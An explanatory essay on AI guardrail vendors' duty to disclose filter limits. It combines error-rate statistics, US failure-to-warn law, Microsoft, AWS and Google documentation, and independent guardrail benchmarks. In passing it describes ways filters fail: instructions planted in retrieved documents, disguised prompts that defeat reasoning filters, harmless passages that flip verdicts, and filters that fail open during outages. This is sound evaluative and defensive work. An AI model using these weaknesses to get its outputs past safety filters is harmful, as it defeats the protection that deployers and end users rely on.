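# What vendors of AI guardrails owe their users when disclosing the limits of protection

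## Guardrails, the people who rely on them, and the duty to warn

A guardrail is software that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI system and blocks, changes or flags it. Businesses put guardrails around chatbots and other products built on large language models, which write text in reply to a user's message. Making such a model perfectly safe through training is extremely hard, so developers add layers around it. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an account of the International AI Safety Report, describes models that are trained to refuse harmful prompts and then have filters on their inputs and outputs after release.

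Guardrails miss things too. A business that relies on one needs to know what the guardrail does not cover, how often it fails and in what conditions. A limits disclosure is a vendor's statement of those facts. Both statistics and law help determine how much disclosure the vendor owes to the business and to the people who use the business's product.

The simplest guardrails are lists of banned words. Others are classifiers, which are models trained on examples to recognise harmful content. *guardscope* (2026), a paper on measuring the controls around AI agents, cites Llama Guard as a model built to do this, and NeMo Guardrails as a toolkit developers use to write their own sequence of checks around a model. Some of these tools are free to download. For example, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a convening on openness in AI, describes NeMo Guardrails as an open-source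 package. A guardrail's vendor is whoever supplies it, whether they sell it or release it openly.

### A hardware shop's chatbot

Suppose a hardware shop adds a chatbot to its website to answer questions about paint, tools and cleaning products, and buys a guardrail package for it. When a customer sends a message, an input filter checks it before it reaches the model and blocks it if, say, it asks how to make a poisonous gas from the shop's products. If the message passes, the model drafts an answer, perhaps using text from product manuals. Those manuals need checking too. Splunk's *What Is a Guardrail in AI?* points out that someone can plant instructions to the model in a document it retrieves. An output filter then checks the draft. If the draft tells the customer to mix bleach with an acid descaler, which releases chlorine, the filter replaces it with a stock reply.

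Both of these are filters, which block or alter content before it reaches the model or the user. A monitor is a guardrail that watches the system and raises an alarm, leaving the response to someone else. The shop's monitor might message the duty manager when a customer writes about wanting to hurt himself. If nobody reads the message until morning, the customer will have had no help by then, even though the monitor worked.

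The vendor supplies the guardrail to the shop, which is the deployer (the business or body that puts it into a product or service), and the customer is the end user. Each knows things that the others do not. The vendor knows what examples it trained the filter on, how the filter did in tests, which languages and topics the tests left out, and what other deployers have complained about. The shop knows, or can find out from its logs, what people write to a hardware shop, which the vendor does not know. The shop also knows whether anyone is available to read the alarms, but it sees the vendor's test results only if the vendor shares them. The customer knows why she asked and which bottles she has under the sink, but she probably does not know that there is a filter.

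The customer can do very little about this. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that a user would have to spend a great deal of time and money to judge whether an AI application is reliable, while the company that made or licensed it can reduce the risk more cheaply. Deployers are better placed because they can at least ask questions. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, suggest that they ask which risks the guardrails do not cover, how consistent they are, what evidence there is that they work, and what happens when they fail. All three work for Luminos.AI, an AI governance company, so they have an interest in the answers being worrying. The questions are still good, and only the vendor can readily answer most of them. The article's example of what guardrails miss, plausible but wrong advice that contains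 no banned word, also applies to the shop.

Better engineering will not remove every miss. A perfect guardrail would stop everything the policy forbids and nothing that it allows. For a language model that can produce any string of text, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that such a guardrail is possible exactly when an algorithm can decide, for any output, whether it breaks the policy. The main step in the proof is that a perfect guardrail would itself be such an algorithm. A ban on a fixed list of phrases meets this condition, but idealised policies that depend on whether a statement is true, or on what code does when it runs, do not. Any guardrail for one of these idealised policies gets infinitely many outputs wrong. The theorem rules out a general promise of perfection, but it sets no minimum for the average error, so a given filter may still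 be very good in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues conclude that an idealised policy of this kind should state the error rate it tolerates, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Guardrails make two kinds of error. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the guardrail lets through. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags. The practical meaning of these rates depends on prevalence, the share of all traffic that is harmful.

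Suppose the shop belongs to a large chain and its chatbot handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. A filter with a 10% miss rate catches 900 of the harmful messages and lets 100 through. With a 1% false alarm rate, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages. Only about 8% of the 10,890 flagged messages are harmful. If the guardrail is a monitor, somebody has to read about eleven false alarms for every harmful message it catches.

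The same guardrail looks far better in a test where half the messages are harmful. Given 1,000 of each kind, it flags 900 harmful messages and 10 harmless ones, so nearly 99% of its flags are right. The vendor can measure the two error rates on its test data, but calculating the 8% also requires the share of the shop's messages that are harmful, so the vendor and the shop need information from each other.

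Most detectors return a score, and the guardrail acts when that score is above a threshold. Splunk describes a scheme with two thresholds, on a scale where a higher score means safer. The software blocks anything under 0.15, passes anything over 0.85 and sends the rest to human reviewers. Moving a threshold trades misses against false alarms. The table applies invented settings to the same million messages. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the guardrail sorts correctly.

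| Setting | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Harmful messages missed | False alarms | Flagged messages that are harmful | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 98.99% |
| Stricter | 5% | 3% | 50 | 29,970 | 3.1% | 97.00% |
| Looser | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 999 | 41.2% | 99.87% |
| Switched off | 100% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 | none flagged | 99.90% |

Harmful messages are so rare that accuracy mostly measures how often the guardrail leaves harmless messages alone. Loosening the guardrail therefore raises accuracy even though more harmful messages get through, and accuracy is highest when the guardrail is off. A vendor can truthfully advertise "99% accurate" for a product that misses one in ten harmful messages, or even one in three.

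### What failure to warn requires

When a seller doesn't disclose a limit like this and someone gets hurt, the natural claim in US law is failure to warn. A seller can be liable under this claim for not telling users about a risk or limit that it knew or should have known about and that users could not be expected to know. Courts have developed the claim in cases about saws, cigarettes, drugs and ships' turbines. Applying it to a guardrail means reasoning by analogy from those cases, and it is also disputed whether software counts as a product.

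The two standard statements of the rule come from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose Restatements summarise the case law but do not bind courts. The older is section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which Hudson (2011) sets out in full in *Lilja v. Humphreys*. A supplier is liable for physical harm if it knows or has reason to know that the thing it supplies is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, has no reason to believe that users will realise this, and fails to take reasonable care to inform them. The section covers things supplied "directly or through a third person" and protects anyone the supplier should expect to use the thing or be endangered by its probable use.

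The newer statement is section 2(c) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which covers inadequate warnings, one of three categories of defect alongside manufacturing and design defects. Under section 2(c), a product is defective when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks and their omission "renders the product not reasonably safe". Section 388 is about the supplier's conduct and section 2(c) about the product's condition, but the difference matters less than it seems. In *Wright v. Brooke Group Ltd*, a cigarette case in the Iowa Supreme Court, Ternus (2002) recalled that Iowa had already given up strict liability for warnings because the seller's conduct is always the issue. According to Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, most American courts now judge these claims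 by reasonableness.

A California decision quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability*, a page of the state's standard jury instructions, holds that a product can be defective solely because it lacks a warning, even if it was flawlessly designed and produced. A filter that performs exactly to specification, including its 10% miss rate, could fall under that rule.

Not knowing about a risk is a weak defence if the vendor could easily have discovered it. Under the Massachusetts model jury instructions, *Breach of Implied Warranty of Merchantability* (2025), it is enough for a warranty claim that the risk was reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale, or that reasonable testing beforehand would have revealed it. A vendor would therefore gain little by saying that it never measured its guardrail's miss rate in Spanish. Massachusetts also recognises a duty to warn after the sale if the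 risk is significant, the seller can identify and reach the people who need the warning, and the danger justifies the burden of warning them. A vendor with customer accounts can easily email every deployer. The duty is much less clear for an open release, because the vendor doesn't know who has downloaded it.

**A risk the user would not realise.** Sellers need not warn of obvious dangers. In *Lilja*, a woman helping a friend remodel a house cut four fingers on a table saw that she knew had no blade guard. Hudson held that the open and obvious danger ruled out a duty to warn under section 388. (The order is not precedent, but the principle is an ordinary one.) A gap in a filter's coverage is not visible the way a missing blade guard is, though a guardrail vendor could argue that everybody knows filters are imperfect. Under the Massachusetts instructions on sophisticated users (people who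 know as much about a danger as the seller does), the seller must show that the user knew or should have known of the "particular danger", although not the exact characteristics that caused it. Knowing that filters sometimes fail seems far from knowing that this one misses a third of dangerous chemical advice. The main dispute in a real case would probably be how specific the user's knowledge must be.

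**Adequacy.** Even when a seller gives a warning, it may be too weak. *Breach of Implied Warranty of Merchantability* directs jurors to compare the warning with what a reasonably careful seller would have written. They also consider whether an average user could understand it, whether it fairly conveyed "the nature and extent" of the potential harm, and whether it was forceful enough. "May not catch all harmful content" conveys the nature of the problem but not its extent.

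**Causation.** The injured person must also show that a warning would have prevented the injury. The customer who breathed in chlorine would have to show that the shop, had it known about the gap, would have acted, for example by tightening the threshold or keeping the chatbot off the subject of chemicals, and that this would have stopped the bad answer. Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. In *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, written while the Restatement (Third) was still in draft, Geistfeld reported that most courts presumed that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. He argued that without this presumption sellers would have too little incentive to warn of risks they cannot remove. The harmful content that a filter still misses is a risk of this kind.

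A vendor can also reply that the dangerous advice came from the model and the guardrail merely failed to stop it. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* explains that suppliers of components generally have to warn only of the risks of their own product, not of the systems it goes into. The U.S. Supreme Court made an exception in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Manufacturers had delivered turbines and pumps to the Navy without the asbestos parts that the equipment needed, and the Navy added them. The Court held that a manufacturer must warn when its product requires such a part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. A guardrail likewise does nothing until someone connects it to a model. The parallel is imperfect because the turbine needed the asbestos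 to run, while the guardrail is there to reduce a danger that already exists. The holding also covers only maritime law. Even under the general rule, the vendor's reply is incomplete, because how often a filter misses is a fact about the vendor's own product.

### Silence, false statements and broken promises

A vendor fails to warn when it stays silent about a risk. If it instead tells the shop that its filter stops 99% of dangerous advice when its own tests showed 90%, the complaint is misrepresentation, because the vendor has said something false.

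A half-truth falls between the two. Ternus held that a manufacturer's silence towards a consumer is not fraud in itself, with two exceptions. The first is a statement meant to influence buyers that misleads without further facts. The second is a statement that was true when the manufacturer made it but that later information has made untrue or misleading. The "99% accurate" filter may fall under the first exception. The second would cover a vendor that publishes a good miss rate, learns of an attack that makes it much worse, and leaves the old figure on its website. Under this rule, a vendor would be safer saying nothing at all, an awkward incentive that the duty to warn counters.

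A warranty is a promise about the goods. It may be express, such as a performance figure in the contract, or implied by law, such as a merchant's promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. The buyer does not have to show that the seller lied. Warranty and tort claims overlap heavily in personal injury cases, and Massachusetts treats an inadequate warning as one way of breaching the implied warranty. But Ternus noted that in Iowa, a buyer with purely economic losses can recover only in warranty. The shop that loses sales because false alarms keep cutting off its customers would have to sue for breach of warranty, while the customer with damaged lungs could sue in tort.

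The shop may have little recourse against the vendor. Sellers can disclaim implied warranties if they follow the statutory form, and Tschider reports that courts rarely strike down clauses that limit AI companies' liability. She also expects defendants to warn excessively so that they can claim the user accepted the risk. But many courts will not hold people to risks described in broad terms, so saying in the terms of service that no filter is perfect may protect the vendor less than stating the filter's miss rate would.

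## What Microsoft and Amazon tell buyers of their AI filters

Microsoft and Amazon both sell filters that the hardware shop could put around its chatbot, and both publish a lot about them. A buyer can find out which languages Microsoft tested and which regions Amazon's image filter works in, but the main product documents do not give a miss rate for either filter.

### Microsoft's list of limits

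Microsoft's filtering service, Azure AI Content Safety, rates text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a severity scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the deployer chooses the level at which to block. Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes about its AI services. According to Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, the notes should help customers make more informed decisions about using those services.

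Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Content Safety, as of late 2024, says in its limitations section that the filter might miss harmful content in languages Microsoft has not trained or tested it on. Microsoft lists eight supported languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. The filter might also miss harmful content in unclear or edited images. It can lag behind new slang and new kinds of abuse, misjudge words whose meaning depends on context, and slow down under heavy traffic. Each request can hold at most 1,000 characters, and shorter texts give more accurate results.

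Some of this is useful. A shop with many Polish-speaking customers, for example, learns that it should test the filter in Polish or look for another one. Other entries are too vague to act on. An "edited" image could be a cropped photo or one altered to get past the filter, and Microsoft does not say how much worse the filter performs on either.

For the hardware shop, the most important limit is that the four categories don't cover accidental harm. Advice to mix bleach with descaler is not hateful, sexual or violent, and a customer who only wants a clean bath is not trying to harm herself. The filter could therefore work as designed and still let the advice through. Microsoft sells other tools that might catch it, but the shop first has to realise that it needs them. Custom categories let a deployer define what to filter with its own examples, and groundedness detection checks an answer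 against source documents such as product manuals.

Microsoft gives no error rates in the note. It explains that "there's no universally applicable estimate of accuracy" because results depend on the customer's use and data. That is true, but a miss rate from a specific test would still be useful. For example, Microsoft could report what percentage of a set of German messages the filter missed at a given severity setting. It says it tested the filter in eight languages, so it presumably has such results.

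Vendors have reasons to withhold such results. Buyers may take a test result as a promise and sue for breach of warranty if the filter does worse. A detailed list of weak spots would also help people get past the filter. This second reason is weaker for an overall miss rate, because anyone with an account can estimate it.

### What it takes for a customer to measure the errors

Microsoft advises customers to measure the filters' errors themselves by collecting examples, having people label them, and establishing baseline rates for false positives and false negatives. It also advises checking whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups or categories. Microsoft suggests starting with 50 rows of text or 50 images per category.

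Fifty messages are enough to find out that a filter is terrible, but not much more. If the filter misses 5 of 50 harmful messages, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. Testing 50 harmless messages reveals even less about false alarms. A filter with a 1% false alarm rate has about a 60% chance of raising none in that test, yet it would raise nearly 10,000 in the hardware chain's million messages.

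Finding the harmful examples is also hard. If one message in a thousand is harmful, somebody would have to read about 50,000 real messages to find 50. The shop could write its own examples, but they would test the filter only against attacks and accidents it had already thought of. Unlike a small shop, Microsoft can spread the cost of a large test over all its customers.

Customers who find errors can change the severity setting, add a list of blocked terms or build a custom category. If none of that works, Microsoft asks them to send its support team the content, the context and an explanation of why the verdict was wrong.

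Microsoft also recommends using Content Safety to support human judgment "rather than fully automating a process", but a chatbot filter has to act within seconds, before anyone at the shop could read the message. Microsoft tells deployers to explain clearly to end users how they moderate content and why they might flag or remove some of it. This would help a customer whose harmless question the filter blocked, but not one who received dangerous advice that the filter missed.

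### Newer pages, and a setting with a misleading label

Microsoft has since made Content Safety part of a wider product called Foundry Safety. The eight tested languages are the same, but Microsoft's wording about other languages is more optimistic. In 2024 it said the filter "might not be able to detect" harmful content in them. It now says that the service can work in other languages, that the quality might vary, and that customers should always do their own testing. It also says that custom categories currently work well only in English.

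A buyer might see none of this. Microsoft advertises support for "more than 100 languages" in its catalogue entry for *Azure AI Content Safety*, last updated in September 2024. Both statements can be true if "support" means only that the software accepts the text and returns a score. The shop with Polish customers would reasonably take it to mean more.

Microsoft's newer documentation also appears to mislabel the filter's thresholds. A deployer can set each category to low, medium or high. The low setting flags content of low severity and above, so it blocks the most. The high setting flags only the most severe content, so it blocks the least. But Microsoft labels the low setting "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive", and repeats these labels in its guide to severity levels. In the 2024 note, Microsoft described the settings correctly and warned that a level set too high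 might let harmful content through. Someone who trusted the new labels when building a homework helper for children would choose "high" and get the loosest setting short of switching the filter off.

Other gaps concern agents, which are models that act through other software, for example by checking stock or placing an order. Microsoft discloses several of them:

- If a deployer gives an agent its own guardrail, that guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model.
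- The filter does not check what the agent sends to other software, or what comes back, unless the deployer has set up those checks.
- Some controls still in preview, including groundedness detection, have no effect on agents even when the deployer has added them to the agent's guardrail.

These are good disclosures. They are specific, and a developer can act on each one without knowing any error rate.

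According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, requests to its service for OpenAI's models go through unfiltered if the built-in filter is down or takes too long. The reply carries the same status code as a successful one, and the only sign of the failure is an error message in one field of the data. Microsoft tells developers to check for this message. A shop that doesn't will run an unfiltered chatbot during an outage without noticing. Microsoft does not say there how often this happens, so the shop can't judge whether to block all replies until the filter is working again.

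### Amazon's "up to" figures

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to AI models through a service called Bedrock, and Bedrock Guardrails is its guardrail package. Unlike Microsoft, Amazon advertises numbers. AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, states that the content filters help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content (text and images) and that its Automated Reasoning checks identify correct answers with "up to 99% accuracy".

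Read literally, "up to 88%" means that at least 12% of the harmful content gets through. The claim would still be true for a customer whose filter blocked only 40%. The shop needs instead a miss rate that the filter is unlikely to exceed.

AWS does not give the information buyers need to interpret its figure for harmful images blocked. The product page does not describe the test set, so the images could have been blatant or subtle. It does not give the threshold used, although AWS advertises the thresholds as configurable and a stricter one blocks more. It also omits the false alarm rate, and a filter could block every harmful image by blocking all images. The page gives no test date, so a buyer cannot tell which version of the filter was tested.

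AWS announced on its News Blog that the image filter could detect and filter harmful content "with up to 88% accuracy", but it is unclear what AWS measured. Being 88% accurate is different from blocking 88% of harmful content. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless images, a filter would be 88% accurate if it missed 4% of the harmful images and wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless ones, or if it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 4%.

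The 99% figure has similar problems. To use Automated Reasoning checks, a developer uploads a document such as an operations manual, which Bedrock turns into logical rules. The developer tests and refines the rules, and the software then checks the model's answers against them. "99% accuracy" in identifying correct answers could mean that 99% of the answers the software approves are correct, that it approves 99% of the correct answers, or that it classifies 99% of all answers correctly. Each would affect the shop differently. The result also presumably depends on how well the customer's document and rules fit the questions people ask.

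On the same page, AWS promises "provably truthful responses", which seems inconsistent with "up to 99%". The software can prove that an answer follows from the rules. But an answer can pass the check and still be dangerous if the shop's manual for the descaler is wrong about what the product reacts with, or if Bedrock has turned a sentence into the wrong rule.

The AWS user guide lists limits that the product page, which gives the 88% figure, leaves out. *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes two tiers. The older Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish, and it cannot detect prompt leakage, in which a user gets the model to reveal its hidden instructions. The Standard tier has "extensive language support" and is "more robust", but AWS doesn't say by how much. According to *Block harmful images with content filters*, the image filter does not handle images with embedded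 video and is only a preview in some regions.

AWS already publishes AI Service Cards, which describe a service's intended uses and limitations in one place and would suit a fuller disclosure. The cards that AWS (2024) announced that December covered several of its Nova and Titan models and its Canvas tool, but not Guardrails.

### Updates that undo a customer's test

Even if the shop collects a large test set, measures both error rates, and picks an acceptable threshold, the result holds only for the version of the filter it tested.

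AWS says in *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* that it periodically updates the models behind its safeguards, and that these updates apply automatically and "require no action on your part". It recommends that customers continue to test their guardrails. Microsoft says it regularly adds new defences to Prompt Shields, its detector for attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.

Automatic updates let a vendor protect every customer against a newly discovered attack at once, including those who would never install an update themselves. But an update that improves the filter on average can make it worse for a particular deployer. Suppose a filter covers ten equally common kinds of harmful content, and an update lowers its overall miss rate from 12% to 8%. The miss rate for dangerous chemical advice could still rise from 5% to 20% if the average for the other nine kinds fell from about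 13% to under 7%. The vendor would be correct to call the update an improvement, but the hardware shop's filter would now miss four times as much of the content the shop worries about most.

A threshold can also become unsuitable when the model that produces the scores changes. If a new model gives the same messages slightly lower scores, a threshold of 0.7 will block fewer of them, even though the shop has changed nothing. AWS acknowledges a version of this problem. It accepts that customers may have reason to stay on the Classic tier for now if they have tuned the thresholds of one safeguard there and have not retested them on Standard. It also says that choosing a tier helps customers keep their setup consistent. But its notice about automatic updates makes no exception for Classic, so it is unclear how consistent that tier is.

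Donoher (2025), a Microsoft customer, wrote in *Updates to content filtering*, a post on Microsoft's question site, that a prompt containing workplace incident reports had triggered the self-harm filter about 60% of the time. A few weeks later, the same prompt passed every time with the same model and settings. He suspected an update but could find no record of one, and he worried that another "stealth" change might bring the problem back. A volunteer moderator, who did not speak for Microsoft, replied that there was no public log of changes to the filter and that Microsoft could adjust it without changing the version number that developers see.

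Lee (2026), a developer at LG Electronics, reported a similar case in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*. The filter had earlier blocked two Korean requests, one for the latest technology news and one for news about Yemen, as high-severity violence, but now rated both as low severity and let them through. Lee asked whether the filter had become more accurate or just less sensitive, and whether customers could see a history of changes. A Microsoft moderator recommended filter settings and recorded the case as resolved, but did not say in the published answer whether the model had changed.

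These are two customers' accounts, and neither proves that Microsoft updated anything. In both cases the filter had probably been wrong before, so an update may well have helped, but the customers had no way to tell whether there had been one. Lee's question is even harder to answer because Korean is not among the eight tested languages. If the same prompt triggers the filter only 60% of the time, as in Donoher's report, a customer who tries each test message once may record a block that the next user will not get.

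A deployer can partly protect itself by saving a fixed set of messages, running each one through the filter several times in a weekly test, and checking whether the verdicts change. This would show that the filter had changed, but only after the new version was in use.

Google handles the problem better. It has published a dated log of changes to its equivalent product, Model Armor, since the product's launch in February 2025, and since May 2026 it has let customers choose a numbered version of the filter. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, Google announced on August 3, 2026 that version 3 would become the standard version on August 31. It later postponed the switch, made it in most regions on September 18, and set December 17 as the retirement date for versions 1 and 2. A customer on version 1 therefore had more than four months from the first announcement to test version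 3 alongside it.

A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Moderation Model Changed* quotes a notice in which OpenAI gave customers one day's warning of an update to its moderation filter but let them stay on a stable version.

Google's log has weaknesses too. In July 2026 Google announced an upgrade to its filter for hate speech, harassment and dangerous content only after making it. Google also describes improvements without giving numbers, as in "significantly reduce false positives". Some entries disclose gaps that must have surprised customers. Until February 2026, Model Armor skipped a message if it detected a different language from the one the developer had specified. A shop that had set the language to English may have had no filtering for customers who wrote in Spanish.

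The table compares what the three companies disclose in these documents.

| Product | Limits named | Error figure | Test conditions | Notice of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | Languages, edited images, context, new kinds of content; newer pages add gaps for agents | None | Eight languages; no test set or results | General statement that it adds defences; no public log, according to a volunteer moderator |
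| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | Languages by tier, embedded video, regions | "Up to 88%" and "up to 99%" | None given with the figures | General statement that updates are automatic |
| Model Armor (Google Cloud) | Languages, maximum length and file size | None | Nine languages; no test set or results | Dated log, numbered versions, retirement dates |

Under the Massachusetts test of an adequate warning, Microsoft describes the nature of its filter's failures fairly well but omits their extent. Amazon gives a figure, 88%, but only for the best case.

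### Why a disclaimer does not fill the gap

A vendor may think its contract already deals with all this. Suppose the shop's contract supplies the filter "as is", disclaims all warranties and caps the vendor's liability at the fees paid over the past year. A court would probably uphold the cap, going by Tschider's account.

Such a clause determines who pays after something goes wrong. Its wording would be the same whether the filter missed 1% of dangerous advice or 40%, so the shop cannot use it to choose a product, set a threshold or decide to keep its chatbot from discussing chemicals. It also doesn't help the customer at home with the bleach, who normally isn't a party to the contract and has probably never heard of the vendor. A vendor could publish its miss rates without changing the disclaimer.

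AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* describes security as a responsibility shared with the customer. AWS protects the infrastructure, and outside auditors regularly test how well it does so. The customer is responsible for matters such as the sensitivity of its data and the laws that apply to it. This division is sensible for servers, where the customer can rely on the audits for AWS's half. For the filter, however, AWS leaves continued testing to the customer without publishing the results of its own tests, and its notice about automatic updates gives no date for the next change.

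## What independent tests of guardrails show

Researchers outside Microsoft and Amazon have measured some of the error rates the companies leave out of their product documents. The results vary widely, even for a single product. Azure AI Content Safety caught about half of the harmful conversations in one test and none of the harmful finance examples in another. Both figures can be right, because a guardrail's miss rate depends on the content the testers chose.

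### Chatbot failures that became public

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked how many publicly reported chatbot failures a guardrail would have caught. They work at Giskard AI, which sells AI testing. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept the 68 with a well-documented conversation. To measure false alarms, they also made a harmless version of each conversation by rewriting the chatbot's replies. The table shows six of the ten moderation systems they tested, along with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model tested for comparison.

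| System | Incidents caught (of 68) | Harmless versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 8 |
| Lakera Guard | 38 | 33 |
| Azure AI Content Safety with Prompt Shields | 33 | 1 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| OpenAI moderation | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, given a list of hazards | 61 | 5 |

Lakera Guard caught more incidents than Azure, but it also flagged nearly half of the harmless conversations, while Azure flagged one. A buyer who saw only the first column would prefer Lakera without knowing about these false alarms. The difference in incidents caught could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 37% to 60% for Azure and 44% to 67% for Lakera.

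The paper's counts are safer to use than its percentages. Its "FPR" column divides wrong flags by all flags, but a false positive rate should divide them by all harmless conversations. The column lists LLM Guard at 40%, but LLM Guard flagged 35 of 68 harmless conversations, or 51%.

The test probably also overstates the accuracy of systems that read one message at a time, including Azure. Le Jeune and colleagues counted an incident as caught if any message from the user or the chatbot set off the filter, but in the harmless versions they checked only the chatbot's messages. If a filter reacted to a provocative question from the user, that would count as a catch in the harmful version but not as a false alarm in the harmless one.

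More than a third of the incidents involved false or invented information, which a filter can't recognise without access to the facts. GPT-4o probably did better partly because its instructions described the ten types of hazard in the collection. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using such a small set as a quantitative benchmark. Embarrassing failures are also more likely to become public than dull ones. The test is good evidence that popular filters miss many of the failures that get deployers into trouble, but it can't be used to calculate a miss rate for the hardware shop.

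### Harm outside a filter's categories

The result of zero for Azure comes from a much larger test. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 policy documents, including social media rules, the EU AI Act and professional guidance for lawyers. They extracted over 1,000 rules, then had language models write examples that break each rule and similar examples that comply with it. They tested 19 guardrails on the resulting benchmark, which has more than 100,000 examples in eight domains. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company that also helped fund the work.

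They report two figures for each guardrail and domain. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guardrail catches, or 100% minus the miss rate. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of harmful examples a guardrail catches, and precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. Azure's recall and F1 are at or near zero in most domains. It caught none of the harmful finance examples, 0.3% of those about law and 1.8% of those about cybersecurity. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails caught 53%, 33% and 80% in the same three domains.

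The finance examples concern such things as fraud, insider trading and money laundering, which fall outside the four categories Microsoft built Content Safety to detect. The zero therefore reflects the product's scope, and it would be unfair to call it a malfunction.

Azure's recall of 11% to 13% on social media is harder to interpret. Social media rules cover hate speech, which is one of Azure's categories, but also misinformation and misuse of the platform, which Azure has no category for. Its recall on hate speech alone could therefore be respectable. Other guardrails' scores also vary widely by category. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 across all the guardrails was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for people misrepresenting their identity.

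A customer who breathes in chlorine is harmed whether the guardrail malfunctioned or was never meant to catch the advice, but the difference affects what the vendor should disclose. A vendor can disclose a gap in scope without running a test, in a sentence such as "This filter does not look for dangerous advice given by accident." To disclose misses within the filter's scope, the vendor has to measure them.

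A guardrail's false alarm rate does not show which kinds of threat it misses. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 on tasks for AI agents. In a hand-picked set of 60 actions, it flagged 85% of those that broke a policy. It flagged only 54% of a set of 35 instructions of the kind that outsiders plant in the data an agent reads. The false alarm rates were 9% and 10%, so a deployer who tracked only false alarms would not have noticed that the miss rate had tripled from 15% to 46%.

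Both sets are small. With 35 instructions, the 95% confidence interval around 54% runs from about 38% to 70%. Ray also gave Llama Guard each instruction without the data around it. A request to make a payment looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know where it came from, so the guardrail might do better or worse in a real agent.

### The same guardrail on different text

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a shop that shows this reasoning to customers needs to filter it too. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrail models on 1,993 user prompts in English and Chinese, and on 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and final answer.

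PolyGuard-8B, which is unrelated to the similarly named benchmark, had the best F1 on prompts, at 91%. It missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. Its F1 was 84% on answers and 83% on reasoning, but fell to 15.25% on reasoning that followed deliberately disguised prompts.

A vendor that advertised only the 91% figure would leave out the conditions in which the product barely works. Using the 15.25% figure to summarize how PolyGuard handles reasoning would be just as misleading, because it comes from one difficult subset. A buyer needs both figures and a description of the prompts used to measure each.

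F1 can mislead buyers because it depends on the share of unsafe prompts in the test set. In the TRACE benchmark, 57% of the prompts are unsafe, so a guardrail that flagged every prompt would have a precision of 57%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 73%. Six of the 18 models scored lower than that, although some of them would be far more usable than a guardrail that flags everything.

Ordinary traffic lowers F1 instead, because few of its messages are harmful. Suppose PolyGuard kept the same two error rates on the hardware chain's million messages, 1,000 of them harmful. It would catch about 904 harmful messages and flag about 91,000 harmless ones, and its F1 would fall from 91% to 2%. The miss rate and false alarm rate are more useful to deployers than F1 because they can combine these rates with the share of harmful messages in their own traffic.

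**Harmless documents.** Text around a message can also change the verdict. Many chatbots look up documents to help them answer, as the shop's does with product manuals. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) ran 6,795 harmful queries through five guardrail models, once alone and once with five harmless passages from Wikipedia. The passages did not make the queries any safer, but they changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. The average miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

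Llama Guard 4 did worst. It changed its verdict on 24% of the queries, and about nine in ten of those changes were from right to wrong, so its miss rate must have risen by about 19 points. When She and colleagues tested the same five models on chatbots' replies, 8.4% of the verdicts changed, and Llama Guard 4 changed its verdicts least often of the three Llama Guard versions. A buyer therefore can't assume that a guardrail that is reliable as an input filter will also be reliable as an output filter.

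On safe queries, the documents mostly corrected errors, so false alarms fell. Extra text of this kind seems to push the guardrails towards a verdict of "safe", much as a looser threshold would. A single passage was enough to cause many of the changes in verdict. Telling the models to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes in most cases, but for four of the five input filters it raised the proportion of changes that were harmful.

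The shop could avoid the problem by sending the filter only the customer's question, but it would then need a separate check for instructions planted in the manuals. Either way, the shop needs to know whether the vendor measured the filter's miss rate on questions alone or on questions with documents attached.

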